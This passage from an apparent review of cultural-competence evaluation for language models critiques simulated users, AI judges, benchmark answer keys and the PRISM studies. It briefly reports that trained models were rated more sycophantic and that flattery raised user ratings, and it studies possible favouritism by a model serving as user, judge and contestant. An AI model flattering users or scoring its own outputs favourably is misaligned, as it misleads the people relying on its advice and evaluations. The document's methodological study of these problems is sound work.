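The calibration errors are less reliable than the averages. Seshadri and colleagues classed tasks as hardest if simulated users had failed them five times in a row. People succeeded on these tasks 30.8% of the time, and the paper concludes that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks. But simulated users with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of these tasks were probably easier than they seemed. When the researchers reran the simulation with a slightly different prompt, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to another difficulty level.

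It is also unclear whether dialect caused the gap in success. AAVE speakers used about as many words, questions and polite expressions per message as the other Americans. The assistant more often took the right action but got the details wrong when talking with AAVE speakers (39.0% of conversations against 25.2%), and the published counts don't explain why. Race and dialect also overlapped completely in this sample, so the study can't separate their effects.

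*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people in the United States. Three people attempted each of τ-bench's 165 retail and airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the assistant. The assistant's success rate was 63.6% with people and higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, at up to 77.8%.

A possible reason is that GPT-4o gives fuller replies than people do and finishes in fewer turns, a pattern that holds across the whole set of conversations. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer answered the assistant's request for details with "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in full sentences and finished in three turns instead of eight.

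| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated users were more polite than people. Polite expressions appeared in 39.2% of simulated users' messages and 19.9% of people's. The rate in their human groups ranged from 15.6% to 24.0%, so none came close to the simulated users' rate.

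Zhou and colleagues combine style, information, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, task success and final ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people score 92.7 when compared with each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek V3.1, scores 76.0, and GPT-5 mini, which plays the user in *CultureConverse*, scores 71.5. One component of the index counts dashes, so the success rates are easier to interpret. Stronger models may not solve the problem, because outside OpenAI's GPT series, a model's general ability did not reliably predict how well it imitated users.

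Both studies asked people to act out tasks that were not their own. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. Some of the human errors may have come from misreading the task sheet, and a real customer is less likely to forget which item they want to return.

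On the other hand, Zhou and colleagues kept only the human conversations that passed a screening by GPT-5. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. This screening could remove some odd but genuine human behaviour and make the gap look smaller than it is.

Neither study covers advice about weddings, funerals or family. Cultural differences have little chance to show when someone is returning an air purifier, and Seshadri and colleagues suspect they would matter more in longer conversations on other subjects. That seems likely but still needs testing.

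### Why personas sound alike

The personas in *CultureConverse* start as little more than demographic labels. The model has to fill in the rest, and it will tend to choose whatever its training text most often associates with such people. Fifty real Malaysian Taoist fathers would include one who dislikes rituals and another who writes very short messages, but a model playing all fifty from the same label is likely to keep producing the most typical father. If its training text is prejudiced, that father may also be a stereotype. Earlier research cited by Seshadri and colleagues found that demographic prompts sometimes produce stereotypes.

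A persona label can also have almost no effect on accuracy. Uzor and colleagues had models answer their Igbo questions as people from either Imo or Ebonyi, two states with different dialects. Accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points between the personas. Each question had the same correct option for both states, so the test could easily have missed a difference in how the personas would speak.

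Tan and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users become formulaic, and they add instructions to prevent this. The first message blends two of 48 opening styles, such as a complaint or a choice between two options. Each later message follows one of 40 reply styles, such as pushing back or admitting something embarrassing. The simulator must write 50 to 150 characters, as if texting a friend, and avoid dashes and phrases such as "save face".

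These instructions probably make the conversations less repetitive, but the variety comes from a list, not from observing people in the ten countries. Software picks the style from the conversation's identification code, so a deferential villager is as likely as a blunt lawyer to be told to push back, although the prompt also includes an instruction to adapt the style to the persona. The Malaysian father who told the assistant that it had missed fire safety may have been following such an instruction to push back.

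The length limit is also a little short, since the Indian prompts in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's logs averaged 197 characters.

Some rules prevent one stereotype but introduce another. For example, the instructions for planning conversations state that Christians do not observe Ghost Month or ancestor worship. This rule stops the model from giving every Chinese persona the same beliefs, but it also excludes a Christian who helps her grandmother with the offerings.

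### Controls with mixed results

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5 mini more human by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and emotional language became rarer. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

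Four models trained to imitate users or characters did no better, scoring between 46.9 and 67.2. One sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent. These were small models that had trouble following the task instructions, so they are a poor test of whether training on human conversations could work.

Seshadri and colleagues tested a simpler control by asking GPT-4o to use polite expressions sparingly. Calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indians, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated user a local name and city reduced India's error by 7.9 points, left Nigeria's almost unchanged and increased Kenya's by 8.6.

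Even the Indian improvement is doubtful. Simulated users given an Indian name and a home in Mumbai succeeded 55.6% of the time, up from 50%, while real Indian participants succeeded 46.2% of the time. The simulated average therefore moved further from that of the people it was supposed to represent, even though the researchers saw no obvious stereotypes in the conversations.

Using several simulators is a more dependable precaution because it at least shows how much the choice of simulator affects the results. With GPT-4o as the assistant on all 115 retail tasks, success ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A company could therefore report a nine-point improvement by changing only the simulator. Simulators that agree could still all be wrong, for example by being too polite.

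### How well AI judges agree with people

The evidence supports using AI judges more for language quality than for cultural accuracy. Uzor and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 1,238 replies that a native-speaking linguist had also scored. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.833 for language quality but less than 0.115 for cultural accuracy, where Gemini's scores were far too high.

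Most of Gemini's own explanations were inadequate, so it probably lacked much of the knowledge it needed to mark the others. The study had only one linguist, but careless marking is unlikely to explain the difference, because the linguist and the judge agreed closely on language.

In the health benchmark of Varadarajan and colleagues, two people and GPT-5.2 checked 50 replies. The people agreed with each other 74% of the time, and GPT-5.2 agreed with one of them 64% of the time and with the other 62%. GPT-5.2's agreement with them is too low to support the researchers' claim that the checklist scores are a robust proxy for human judgement. When GPT-5.2 had the earlier conversations, its replies met about 29% of the recommendations. Two judges who each said "met" at random 29% of the time would agree on 0.29² + 0.71², or 59%, of the items. The chance level for these 50 replies may have been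 different, but 62% could be only slightly better than guessing.

Tan and colleagues ran a much larger check for *CultureConverse*. They recruited 42 annotators, matched to the regions and languages of 1,250 conversations, and collected three independent ratings of each conversation. The judge, GPT-5 mini, was within one point of the annotators' average for 90.1% of the scores, while pairs of annotators were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The average difference was 0.581 points for the judge and 0.727 between annotators.

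The comparison favours the judge and adds to its apparent lead over the people, because an average of three ratings is steadier than a single rating and so easier to match. If the annotators' errors were independent and roughly normal, a fourth annotator would differ from the average of the other three by about 0.727 × √(2/3), or 0.59 points. GPT-5 mini's 0.581 is almost the same, so by this measure it did about as well as one more person would have, which is a good result given its low cost.

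### Why agreement within one point is lenient

A judge can match people this closely without reading the conversations. Suppose people rate ten replies, and most of them get a 4. A judge that gives every reply a 4 matches most of those ratings exactly, while a stricter judge that ranks the replies in the same order as people do but scores each one a point lower matches none.

| Replies | People's score | Judge that always says 4 | Stricter judge |
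|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Within one point | | 90% | 100% |
| Average difference | | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The judge that always gives a 4 does about as well as GPT-5 mini on both published measures. It is off by more than a point only on the worst reply, which might be the one that offends someone. The stricter judge would rank assistants correctly, but its average difference is twice as large.

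Most scores in the real sample are probably high too. The annotators read conversations in which the assistant had seen the hidden taboos and signs of success, and GPT-5 mini gave conversations of that type an average of 4.41 for assistance. The published agreement figures are therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 mini recognises bad advice. A more informative figure would be how often it also gave a low score to replies that people scored 1 or 2.

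One low score from the judge looks wrong. A Christian user in Malaysian Borneo says that a neighbour brought tuak, a local rice wine, to a dinner and now expects a favour in return. The assistant suggests giving back a jar of tuak. The judge scored this 1 out of 5 for harmlessness because its hidden list included a warning against offering alcohol to Muslim guests. The user later asks for wording suitable for "mixed neighbours", but this neighbour brought tuak to the dinner and is unlikely to be offended by receiving some.

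The judge's strictness also varied by region. Over all six ratings, it scored Vietnamese conversations 0.447 points lower than the annotators did and Japanese ones 0.089 points higher. The Vietnamese annotators may have been generous, but the gap between the two regions, more than half a point, is still much larger than the 0.165-point spread between identities that Tan and colleagues present as a sign of bias in the assistant.

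People who read a conversation may also judge it differently from those who took part. In the τ-bench study by Zhou and colleagues, participants rated an assistant they had just used. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations higher by 18% of the scale overall and by 55% for how human the assistant seemed. The annotators for *CultureConverse* didn't need the assistant's help with a task of their own, such as planning a wedding, and had no reason to get annoyed with it. Their ratings may therefore be closer to a model's than users' ratings would be.

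### One model in three roles

In *CultureConverse*, GPT-5 mini simulates the user, scores the assistants and ranks first among them. Its roles as user and judge could raise its own score. As the judge, it may give higher scores to replies that resemble its own. As the user, it may write requests that are easy for it to interpret as the assistant. It also decides when the assistant has met each goal, so an assistant that gives advice similar to its own may get through the plan more smoothly.

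The results don't show whether any of this happened. The three top-ranked models were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, all from OpenAI. They may be the best assistants, or the judge may give higher scores to the way OpenAI's models write. GPT-OSS 120B, also from OpenAI, scored slightly below average, which is evidence against a preference for all of the company's models.

Tan and colleagues compared 11 possible judges, and all 165 groups of three, with the human ratings. GPT-5 mini had the closest agreement of any single judge. The best group reduced the average difference from 0.581 to 0.540 but was within one point of people less often (86.4%). So the researchers did not overlook a clearly better judge among the 11, and averaging three of them would not have brought the scores much closer to people's.

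The comparison with human ratings does not rule out favouritism. The 1,250 conversations apparently all contain GPT-5 mini's own replies, so they can't show whether the judge favours those replies over Claude's or Llama's. On average, people scored the replies higher than all 11 judges did, so favouritism could even have brought GPT-5 mini's scores closer to the human ratings. A direct test would be to score all 18 assistants again with a judge from another company, then repeat the conversations with a different model as the user. If GPT-5 mini still came first, circularity would be a poor explanation for its lead.

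The health benchmark has the same weakness, since GPT-5.2 again had all three roles. It scored highest when models received the earlier conversations, but its lead over Qwen was only 0.006, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when the prompt stated the norms. Any advantage was therefore too small to keep GPT-5.2 in first place throughout. Uzor and colleagues guarded against this problem by leaving Gemini's own replies out of the set that Gemini judged.

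### What simulation is good for

Simulated users have advantages besides lower cost. Researchers can start 18 assistants from the same request with the same hidden facts, and another team can repeat the test a year later. Simulated users also spare people some unpleasant work. One *CultureConverse* persona is a young woman in Singapore who has just lost her mother and has to arrange the seventh-day rites around her night shifts, and researchers should not ask a bereaved person to have that conversation with 18 chatbots.

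Simulation works well for finding faults. If an assistant recommends pork for a Muslim guest, the advice is bad whether a person or a model typed the question. Developers can also use simulated conversations to check whether a change to an assistant fixed a known problem. A large difference between two assistants in simulation is also reasonable evidence of a real difference, if it persists with other simulators and judges and neither assistant's own model is used as a simulator or judge.

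How often a fault occurs depends on what users type and how they react, so a finding that 81% of simulated conversations avoid every listed problem does not mean that 81% of real ones would. Comparisons between cultures need even more caution, because the simulated user may resemble one group much more than another. The American dialect results suggest that a test with simulated users could completely miss a difference in how well a model serves each group.

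Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare assistants broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and includes both easy and hard cases. They also recommend reporting whether the ranking stays the same. A few hundred human conversations per assistant could reveal a large disagreement with the simulation, but would not be enough to distinguish between two assistants whose scores differ by a tenth of a point.

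## Who stands for a culture and who decides the right answer

Having people repeat part of a simulated test helps only if those people are suitable. Someone has to decide whose opinions count as Egyptian or Nigerian, and what to do when those people disagree. Designers of static benchmarks make the same decisions when they write an answer key.

### Why tests use nationality and language

Nationality and language are the usual proxies for culture, mainly because they are easy to record. A better reason for using nationality is that schools, media and the cost of living tend to be fairly similar within a country, and all of these can shape people's values (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016, *Does Country Equate with Culture?*).

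"Does Country Equate with Culture?" says that country can stand in for culture only if people within a country have similar values and people in different countries have different ones. It combines 558 studies that used Hofstede's dimensions and finds that about 80% of the variation in values lay within countries. The results suggest that it may make more sense to talk about the cultures of professions or social classes than of countries. Some borders also had little to do with culture when they were drawn. The British, for example, created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience.

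Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues, in *On “Nationology”*, defend using nations to study culture. They argue that culture is collective by definition, and that averaging over many people removes random variation and reveals a nation's central tendencies. There is good evidence that such tendencies exist. For *PLURAL*, a dataset of value preferences, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the survey answers of 500 people from Brazil, India, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. It identified a person's country 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

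This is compatible with the 80% figure. Suppose values follow a bell curve and a fifth of the variation is between countries. In a typical pair of countries, a random person from the lower-scoring country would then outscore a random person from the higher-scoring one about a third of the time. Someone guessing which of the two countries a person came from would be right about 61% of the time from one value, and about 90% of the time from 20 unrelated values.

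A long list of a person's answers can reveal their nationality, even though nationality predicts any single answer poorly. This is a problem for benchmarks because a test question usually concerns one custom or value. Prices and laws are an exception because people in the same place mostly share them, whatever they believe.

Using a language to stand for a culture has similar problems. Oh and colleagues cite research in which annotators from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore and South Africa, all working in English, disagreed significantly about what counts as hate speech.

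### What a country label hides

To build a benchmark called INDICA, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (*Common to Whom?*, 2026) asked five people in each of five Indian regions 611 questions about everyday life. They recorded an answer for a region only if at least four of its five participants agreed. All five regions had a recorded answer for 132 of the questions, and those answers matched on only 52 (39.4%).

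Some of the differences are real. The traditional game at harvest festivals is jallikattu, a bull-taming contest, in the South and kite flying in Central India. Shops discount most around Diwali in several regions but around Durga Puja in the East. Other differences probably come from the method. The researchers counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as a disagreement about fabrics for celebrations, and with five people per region, some mismatches will be due to chance. The true rate of agreement among Indians is probably higher than 39.4%, but a question that begins "In India" can still have several right answers.

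Yao and colleagues compared groups within China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore by age, gender, region and ethnicity. On a standard questionnaire about values, the average difference between groups within a culture was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures. Small groups give noisier averages, which inflates the first figure, and the second may be low because four Asian societies may differ less from each other than from Brazil or Norway. Even so, surveying only young people or city dwellers could misrepresent a country almost as badly as surveying a neighboring country instead.

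Benchmarks tend to leave out migrants and people with mixed backgrounds entirely. CulturalBench accepted only people with the right nationality and upbringing, and Yao and colleagues looked for consistent evidence across nationality, ethnicity, residence, language, family background and the culture people said they belonged to. These rules are sensible for finding people who know local customs. But a woman who grew up in Toronto with Korean parents might fail the screening for both Korea and Canada, and she may be the kind of user who needs help with an email to a Korean relative.

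### A country that splits 60/40

Suppose 60% of a country's families expect a dinner guest to leave a little food, while the other 40% prefer an empty plate, like the one Michael left in NormAd's story. People from both groups ask a chatbot what to tell a foreign friend who is coming to dinner. The answer key contains the majority custom.

| Assistant | Score against the key | Users whose own custom it gives |
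|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority custom | 100% | 60% |
| Picks at random, with 60/40 odds | 60% | 52% |
| Works out the family's custom from the conversation, correctly 90% of the time | 58% | 90% |

The assistant that serves people best gets the lowest score, because its answer differs from the answer key whenever it correctly identifies a family in the minority. The assistant that answers at random, in the same proportions as the population, would get a perfect score on a survey benchmark, but it helps the fewest people.

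It also matters who the 40% are, although an assistant that always gives the majority answer scores 100% on the benchmark regardless. If they belong to one region or religion and are in the minority on every question, the assistant will fail only them, and every time. If the splits on different questions are unrelated, everyone gets an unsuitable answer about 40% of the time.

The stored answer may not be the majority's. With five randomly chosen annotators, the most common answer would be the minority custom 32% of the time. CulturalBench's requirement that four of five agree would remove about 58% of questions like this one, but roughly a fifth of the rest would still have the minority custom as the correct answer.

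### How benchmark designers think about culture

Anthropologists have argued for decades that disagreement is a normal part of culture. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) draw on that tradition to examine 20 benchmarks, some about social bias or morality, and identify six recurring problems. They distinguish four ways of framing culture: as knowledge (facts and traditions), as preference (shared attitudes, often taken from surveys), as dynamics (what people do in a particular situation and audience), and as bias (stereotypes in a model's output). Most of the prominent benchmarks use the first two.

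- Data comes from sources such as Reddit and Wikipedia, which overrepresent Western, urban and male users.
- Designers treat countries as if they were cultures.
- A few annotators represent a whole group.
- Survey scales and yes/no questions replace moral reasoning.
- The majority's judgement becomes the truth, and disagreement becomes noise.
- Questions leave out the history, relationships and power that give a norm its meaning.

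The review's details about individual benchmarks are less reliable than its list of problems. Its table has 21 benchmarks, and AlKhamissi and colleagues mark only six for equating country with culture. They leave out CulturalBench and NormAd, though both sort their questions by country. They also list NormAd among the benchmarks that treat majority votes as truth, although its norms come from the Cultural Atlas. Still, all six problems on the list are easy to recognise in the tests discussed so far.

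AlKhamissi and colleagues would keep the nation as "one layer among many" and, where people disagree, record the disagreement as data and accept more than one answer. They acknowledge that they did not study how benchmarks affect real applications, so it is unknown whether a test built on their advice would lead to models that serve people better.

Oh and colleagues argue that cultural assumptions enter every evaluation, not just cultural benchmarks, through the choice of tasks, the definition of a good answer, and the language and setting of the test. They cite a finding that 28% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, require culturally sensitive knowledge, and that accounting for this can change the ranking of models. Their other examples include classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, which is of little use where alcohol is prohibited, and scoring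 essays for clear structure. Western readers often prefer a concise, linear argument, while some East Asian readers favour a more dialectical style.

The argument is convincing for writing and advice but much weaker for arithmetic, and by the same count 72% of MMLU questions don't need such knowledge. The position paper has no experiments of its own, so it can't show how much the assumptions distort scores. It still gives developers a good reason to check their ordinary writing tests as well as their cultural ones.

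In April 2026, Branco and colleagues made a narrower criticism of questions whose answers are generalisations. One question in BLEnD is what young people from Spain usually drink at a nightclub. The answer allows exceptions, and people who notice different exceptions will give different answers. Branco and colleagues argue that such questions also invite stereotypes.

Their alternative is a set of 327 questions in Portuguese, each with a single factual answer that anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal should know, such as the year of the republican revolution. The questions avoid naming Portugal. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 35.8% right, and 77.7% when prompted to assume a Portuguese context. The same prompt made almost no difference on Portuguese questions in the style of BLEnD. So most of the model's errors on the new test came from not assuming the right country, a problem the older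 design could not reveal.

Branco and colleagues get clear answers by excluding whatever people disagree about. The year of a revolution has one correct answer, but knowing it doesn't help a user who wants advice on hosting a dinner. The guidelines let the question writers, nine undergraduates aged 19 to 25, decide what belongs to Portuguese culture, and a group of pensioners might have chosen differently.

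### Competing standards of correctness

If a question has no single right answer, a test needs another way to decide which answers to reward. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, sorts datasets by whether the reference judgement comes from a whole population, a subgroup, a persona or an individual. Cultural tests use at least five standards for choosing which answers to reward.

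| Standard | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | Most of the annotators | It is wrong for everyone else |
| Accepted range | Annotators, with room for disagreement | The middle may suit neither side of a divided country |
| A persona's stated preferences | Whoever wrote the persona, often a language model | No real person has to be satisfied |
| Community-written criteria | Members of the community | They may describe what people are supposed to want |
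| The user's own rating | The person in the conversation | People can rate a harmful reply highly |

Havaldar and colleagues calculate the accepted range from the mean and spread of three people's choices, so it at least allows for some disagreement. The health benchmark of Varadarajan and colleagues allows for more by using personas. One Afghan persona follows a norm that another rejects, so the same advice can be right for one and wrong for the other. But a model wrote the recommendations that define good advice, and the benchmark did not require Afghan patients to approve them.

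Agarwal and colleagues instead start from real people, 100 survey respondents from each of 20 countries. They had language models turn the respondents' answers into about 500,000 sets, each with a request, a reply the person should prefer and one the person should like less. The respondents never saw these replies. The researchers later showed replies from trained models to 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan and asked which reply was more typical of values commonly held in that country. They avoided asking for personal preferences because such a small group can't represent a nation. That makes sense for their purpose, but an Indian user could consider a reply typically Indian and still prefer the other one.

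Yao and colleagues let members of a community write the criteria. Participants choose a topic, such as obligations to parents, write three to five principles about how people are expected to behave, and rank the principles by importance. They do this twice, once for their own views and once for what they think their community expects.

The two sets of answers were similar but not the same. Yao and colleagues warn that people's ideas about their community may overstate its most visible norms and lag behind changes in private opinion. Which set a test should use depends on the request. For a wedding speech, the guests' expectations matter a lot, even if the speaker disagrees with them. For advice about whether to marry, the user's own values should count for more.

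Participants also sometimes reached the same conclusion for different reasons. One from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first stressed accuracy and the second stressed public order. Their answers would look identical in an answer key that stored only "agree", though they would probably want different essays on the subject.

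### Letting users rate their own conversations

The best-known attempt to use people's own ratings is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They wrote their own opening messages, some on a subject of their choice and others on something related to their values or a local controversy. Up to four models replied, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, for 3.4 turns on average.

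Because each rating is linked to a detailed profile, researchers can study individuals without assuming that they speak for a country. In a result relevant to the idea of cultural alignment, participants rated agreement with their own values as less important on average than factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement with their values averaged 54, though ratings varied widely, while the other three qualities averaged between 86 and 89.

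All of PRISM's participants spoke English, and the sample leans towards White, Western and educated people. Its models are now very old and had instructions to keep replies under 50 words. PRISM is therefore most useful as a design that later projects could improve.

*Community Alignment*, a dataset from a team led by Meta, addresses the problem that people can only choose among the replies they see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, a religious person's rating shows only which secular reply they disliked least.

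When a model produced four replies to an everyday request, on average only 15% of the sets contained one that leaned towards traditional values. Asking for four replies "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used that method to collect 233,319 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

They also surveyed 15,000 people in those countries, using model-generated replies that they had curated by hand to differ in values. Preferences varied widely within every country, and the English replies of 21 models matched only 41% of people's preferences. The variation is partly noise, because each person saw 20 requests, perhaps seven of them about any one dimension of values, and even people with identical views would have got somewhat different scores. But the models' replies were nearly all on the same side, which noise can't explain.

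*PRISM-X* (2026), the direct sequel to PRISM, tests whether training a model on personal ratings helps the people who gave them. In September 2025, Kirk, Liu and colleagues brought back 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries. Each chatted with four assistants without knowing which was which. The assistants included the original Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and two trained versions of it.

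| Assistant | Rating compared with the original model (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings | +4.33 |
| Also adapted to the participant's own ratings | +5.78 |
| Given a written description of the participant | −3.61 |

Training on a varied group's ratings clearly helped, but adapting to the individual added only about a point and a half. Written descriptions of the user, which always included demographic details, made people like the replies less, largely because the replies were shorter. Some of these replies came from a much larger 70B version of Llama, but model size made little difference. These results are weak support for the idea that a model needs to know which group a user belongs to.

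An AI judge also scored the trained models half a point higher on a ten-point scale of sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise). Each extra point of sycophancy went with an increase of 2.25 points in participants' ratings, compared with 4.88 for specific, concrete content. If those relationships are causal, flattery accounts for about one point of the improvement in ratings and more specific replies for about two.

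So the ratings mostly rewarded something useful, but they can't be the only standard, because someone who has spent a few minutes with an assistant doesn't yet know whether its advice was good or its praise was deserved.

### Why tests still need groups

If developers ignore culture and just try to make each user happy, the average rating can hide a group that the model serves badly. If 90% of users rate an assistant 74 out of 100 and the other 10% rate it 34, the average is still 70. Without some record of who the users are, nobody can find out that the unhappy 10% all write in Tamil, for example.

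For INDICA, Madhusudan and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79 questions that didn't mention a region, with answers from different regions of India as the options. The models chose answers from Central and North India 30–40% more often than expected, and those from the East and West less often. A dataset that recorded only nationality would have labelled all the answers Indian and hidden this regional pattern.

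These results support recording which groups people belong to, but they don't require using a group's majority view as the answer key. A tester can ask each person whether a reply suited them, then compare the answers by region, religion, class, age or language. The comparison will also show that some of these groupings don't matter.

Comparing average ratings between groups can mislead, since people from different countries use rating scales differently. A safer method, used in PRISM-X, is to have each person rate two assistants and then compare the difference between those ratings across groups. If Japanese users prefer one assistant by ten points and Americans prefer the other, a Japanese tendency to choose middling scores can't explain the reversal.

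### When a local norm is a poor guide

Oh and colleagues stress that taking cultural differences seriously doesn't mean accepting every norm uncritically. The simplest case is a user who has already rejected one. Suppose most people in a student's country think children should let their parents choose their degree, and she asks for help telling her father that she is leaving medicine for design. An answer key based on the majority view might favour a reply that talks her out of it. A good reply would help her write the message and draw on the norm to word it respectfully. The norm is useful information about her father, but it shouldn't decide what she does.

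Health advice is different because the user may agree with the norm. One norm in Varadarajan and colleagues' benchmark is to stop taking prescribed medicine when the symptoms go away. Someone with high blood pressure who feels fine might rate a reply that accepts this more highly than one that urges them to ask a doctor first. Whether it is safe to stop is a medical question, so neither the user's rating nor the community's opinion is a good standard here. Culture should still affect how the assistant explains the danger and whether it suggests involving the family.

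The hardest cases involve people who are not in the conversation. A landlord might ask for an advertisement that discourages tenants of another religion. Most of the neighbours might approve, and the landlord might give the advertisement the top rating, but the tenants would not get to rate it. A test that rewards a refusal applies a standard from outside the conversation, such as anti-discrimination law or a principle of equal treatment. People disagree about those standards too, so the designers should state which ones they used and score such items separately. Otherwise, a low score could mean either that a model got a culture's norms wrong or that it identified a norm correctly and refused to follow it.

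## What an evaluation built on interaction would have to record

After designers settle which standard applies to a reply, they have to decide what to record about the whole conversation. An overall rating is of little use because a low one could mean that the model lacked a local fact, guessed the wrong country, used the wrong tone or repeated an error the user had corrected, and each fault needs a different remedy.

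### Defining the quality before measuring it

"Serving people from different cultures well" is too vague to measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend a four-level procedure from the social sciences. The background concept is the vague idea. The systematised concept is an explicit definition that ties the idea to things an observer could see, such as a user having to correct the model's guess about their country. The instruments are the tools for observing those things, such as annotation guidelines and scoring rules, and the measurements are the results. Keeping the definition separate from the instruments lets people without technical training, such as ordinary chatbot users in Indonesia, debate what counts as good service before anyone writes scoring software.

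Cultural benchmarks often don't define the capability they test. In *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation*, Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues (2026) found researchers using "cultural awareness", "sensitivity" and "competence" interchangeably, sometimes within one paper. They propose a separate meaning for each term. Awareness is whether a model knows something about a culture, sensitivity is how it frames what it knows, and competence is whether it can adapt as the conversation develops. Their example is a Japanese user who wants help apologising to an older colleague. A model might know that Japanese workplaces value formality but present this as a rule for every office in Japan. Or it might know this and frame it well, but then ignore what the user adds about the colleague.

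In *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) say a model has to sense that a request depends on culture, work out which culture is relevant, and then write an accurate and suitable reply. Clues to the culture can conflict, as when an American internet address comes with the British word "flat". If there are no clear clues, they want the model to acknowledge the ambiguity instead of assuming a Western user. These steps are a good guide to what to record, because each can fail separately and the transcript can show which one failed. Under Nejadgholi and colleagues' idea of competence, the record would also include later turns.

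Both frameworks are mainly about what the model does. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, add the effect on the person. They want evaluators to base scenarios on users' real goals, trace how a model's behaviour affects people, and choose a form of human participation that suits the question. Their main concern is harm that builds up over weeks, such as emotional dependence, but tracing effects on people is also relevant to ordinary advice, because an annotator can label a reply respectful without knowing whether it helped anyone.

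*CuBEs* (2026) points out that two more general attempts at realistic testing don't treat culture as part of the real-world context: GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable tasks, and Bloom, Anthropic's framework for automated tests of behaviour.

### Ten things to record

| What to record | How | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Sample from the logs of consenting users in each country | High scores on subjects that few people ask about |
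| How the background became known | Mark the first clue and its type: explicit label, implicit cue or account data such as location | A missed cue, or a model that responds only to explicit labels |
| Language | Label the language of every message, including mixed messages and switches | Replies in the wrong language, or users giving up on their own |
| Style | Note speech level, directness and form of address, along with the situation and the relationship | Correct information in an unsuitable manner |
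| Asking, assuming and correcting | For each important missing fact, note who raised it, when, and whether later replies took it into account | Wrong guesses that persist |
| The user's effort | Count the words and minutes the user spends on explaining context and repairing replies | A model that works only for people who do extra work |
| Task outcome | Inspect the finished text or plan, and ask later what the user did with it | Pleasant conversations that don't help |
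| The user's own judgement | Ask for a private rating, a reason and a choice between two assistants | Replies that satisfy the answer key but not the person |
| Return or abandonment | Offer free, voluntary access for several weeks and ask people who stop why they did | Users who leave without complaining |
| Subgroup | Let users describe their region, religion, languages, age and so on, with the option to decline | A good average that hides a badly served group |

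One drawback of sampling from real use is that many requests have little to do with culture. Suppose 10% of requests depend strongly on culture, and a model fails on 30% of those and 5% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is only 7.5%, and a random sample of 1,000 conversations contains about 100 culture-dependent ones. Researchers could draw half of the sample from culture-dependent requests, report the two failure rates separately, and weight them at 10% and 90% for the overall figure.

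The record of questions and assumptions should include needless questions. Otherwise, developers could raise their scores by training models to ask about everything. The record should also show whether the user or the model noticed a problem first, because a high helpfulness score can hide this, as it did in the Malaysian wedding conversation.

Ratings can also fail to show how much effort a user made. Suppose two students want the same email to a professor. The first writes 30 words and accepts the draft. The second writes 30 words, then another 45 to explain that the professor is much older and that the draft sounds like a demand. Both might rate the final email 80 out of 100, although the second student had to write two and a half times as much. Oh and colleagues call this extra work a "cultural prompt engineering tax", and one of their examples is having to tell a model which language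 to reply in.

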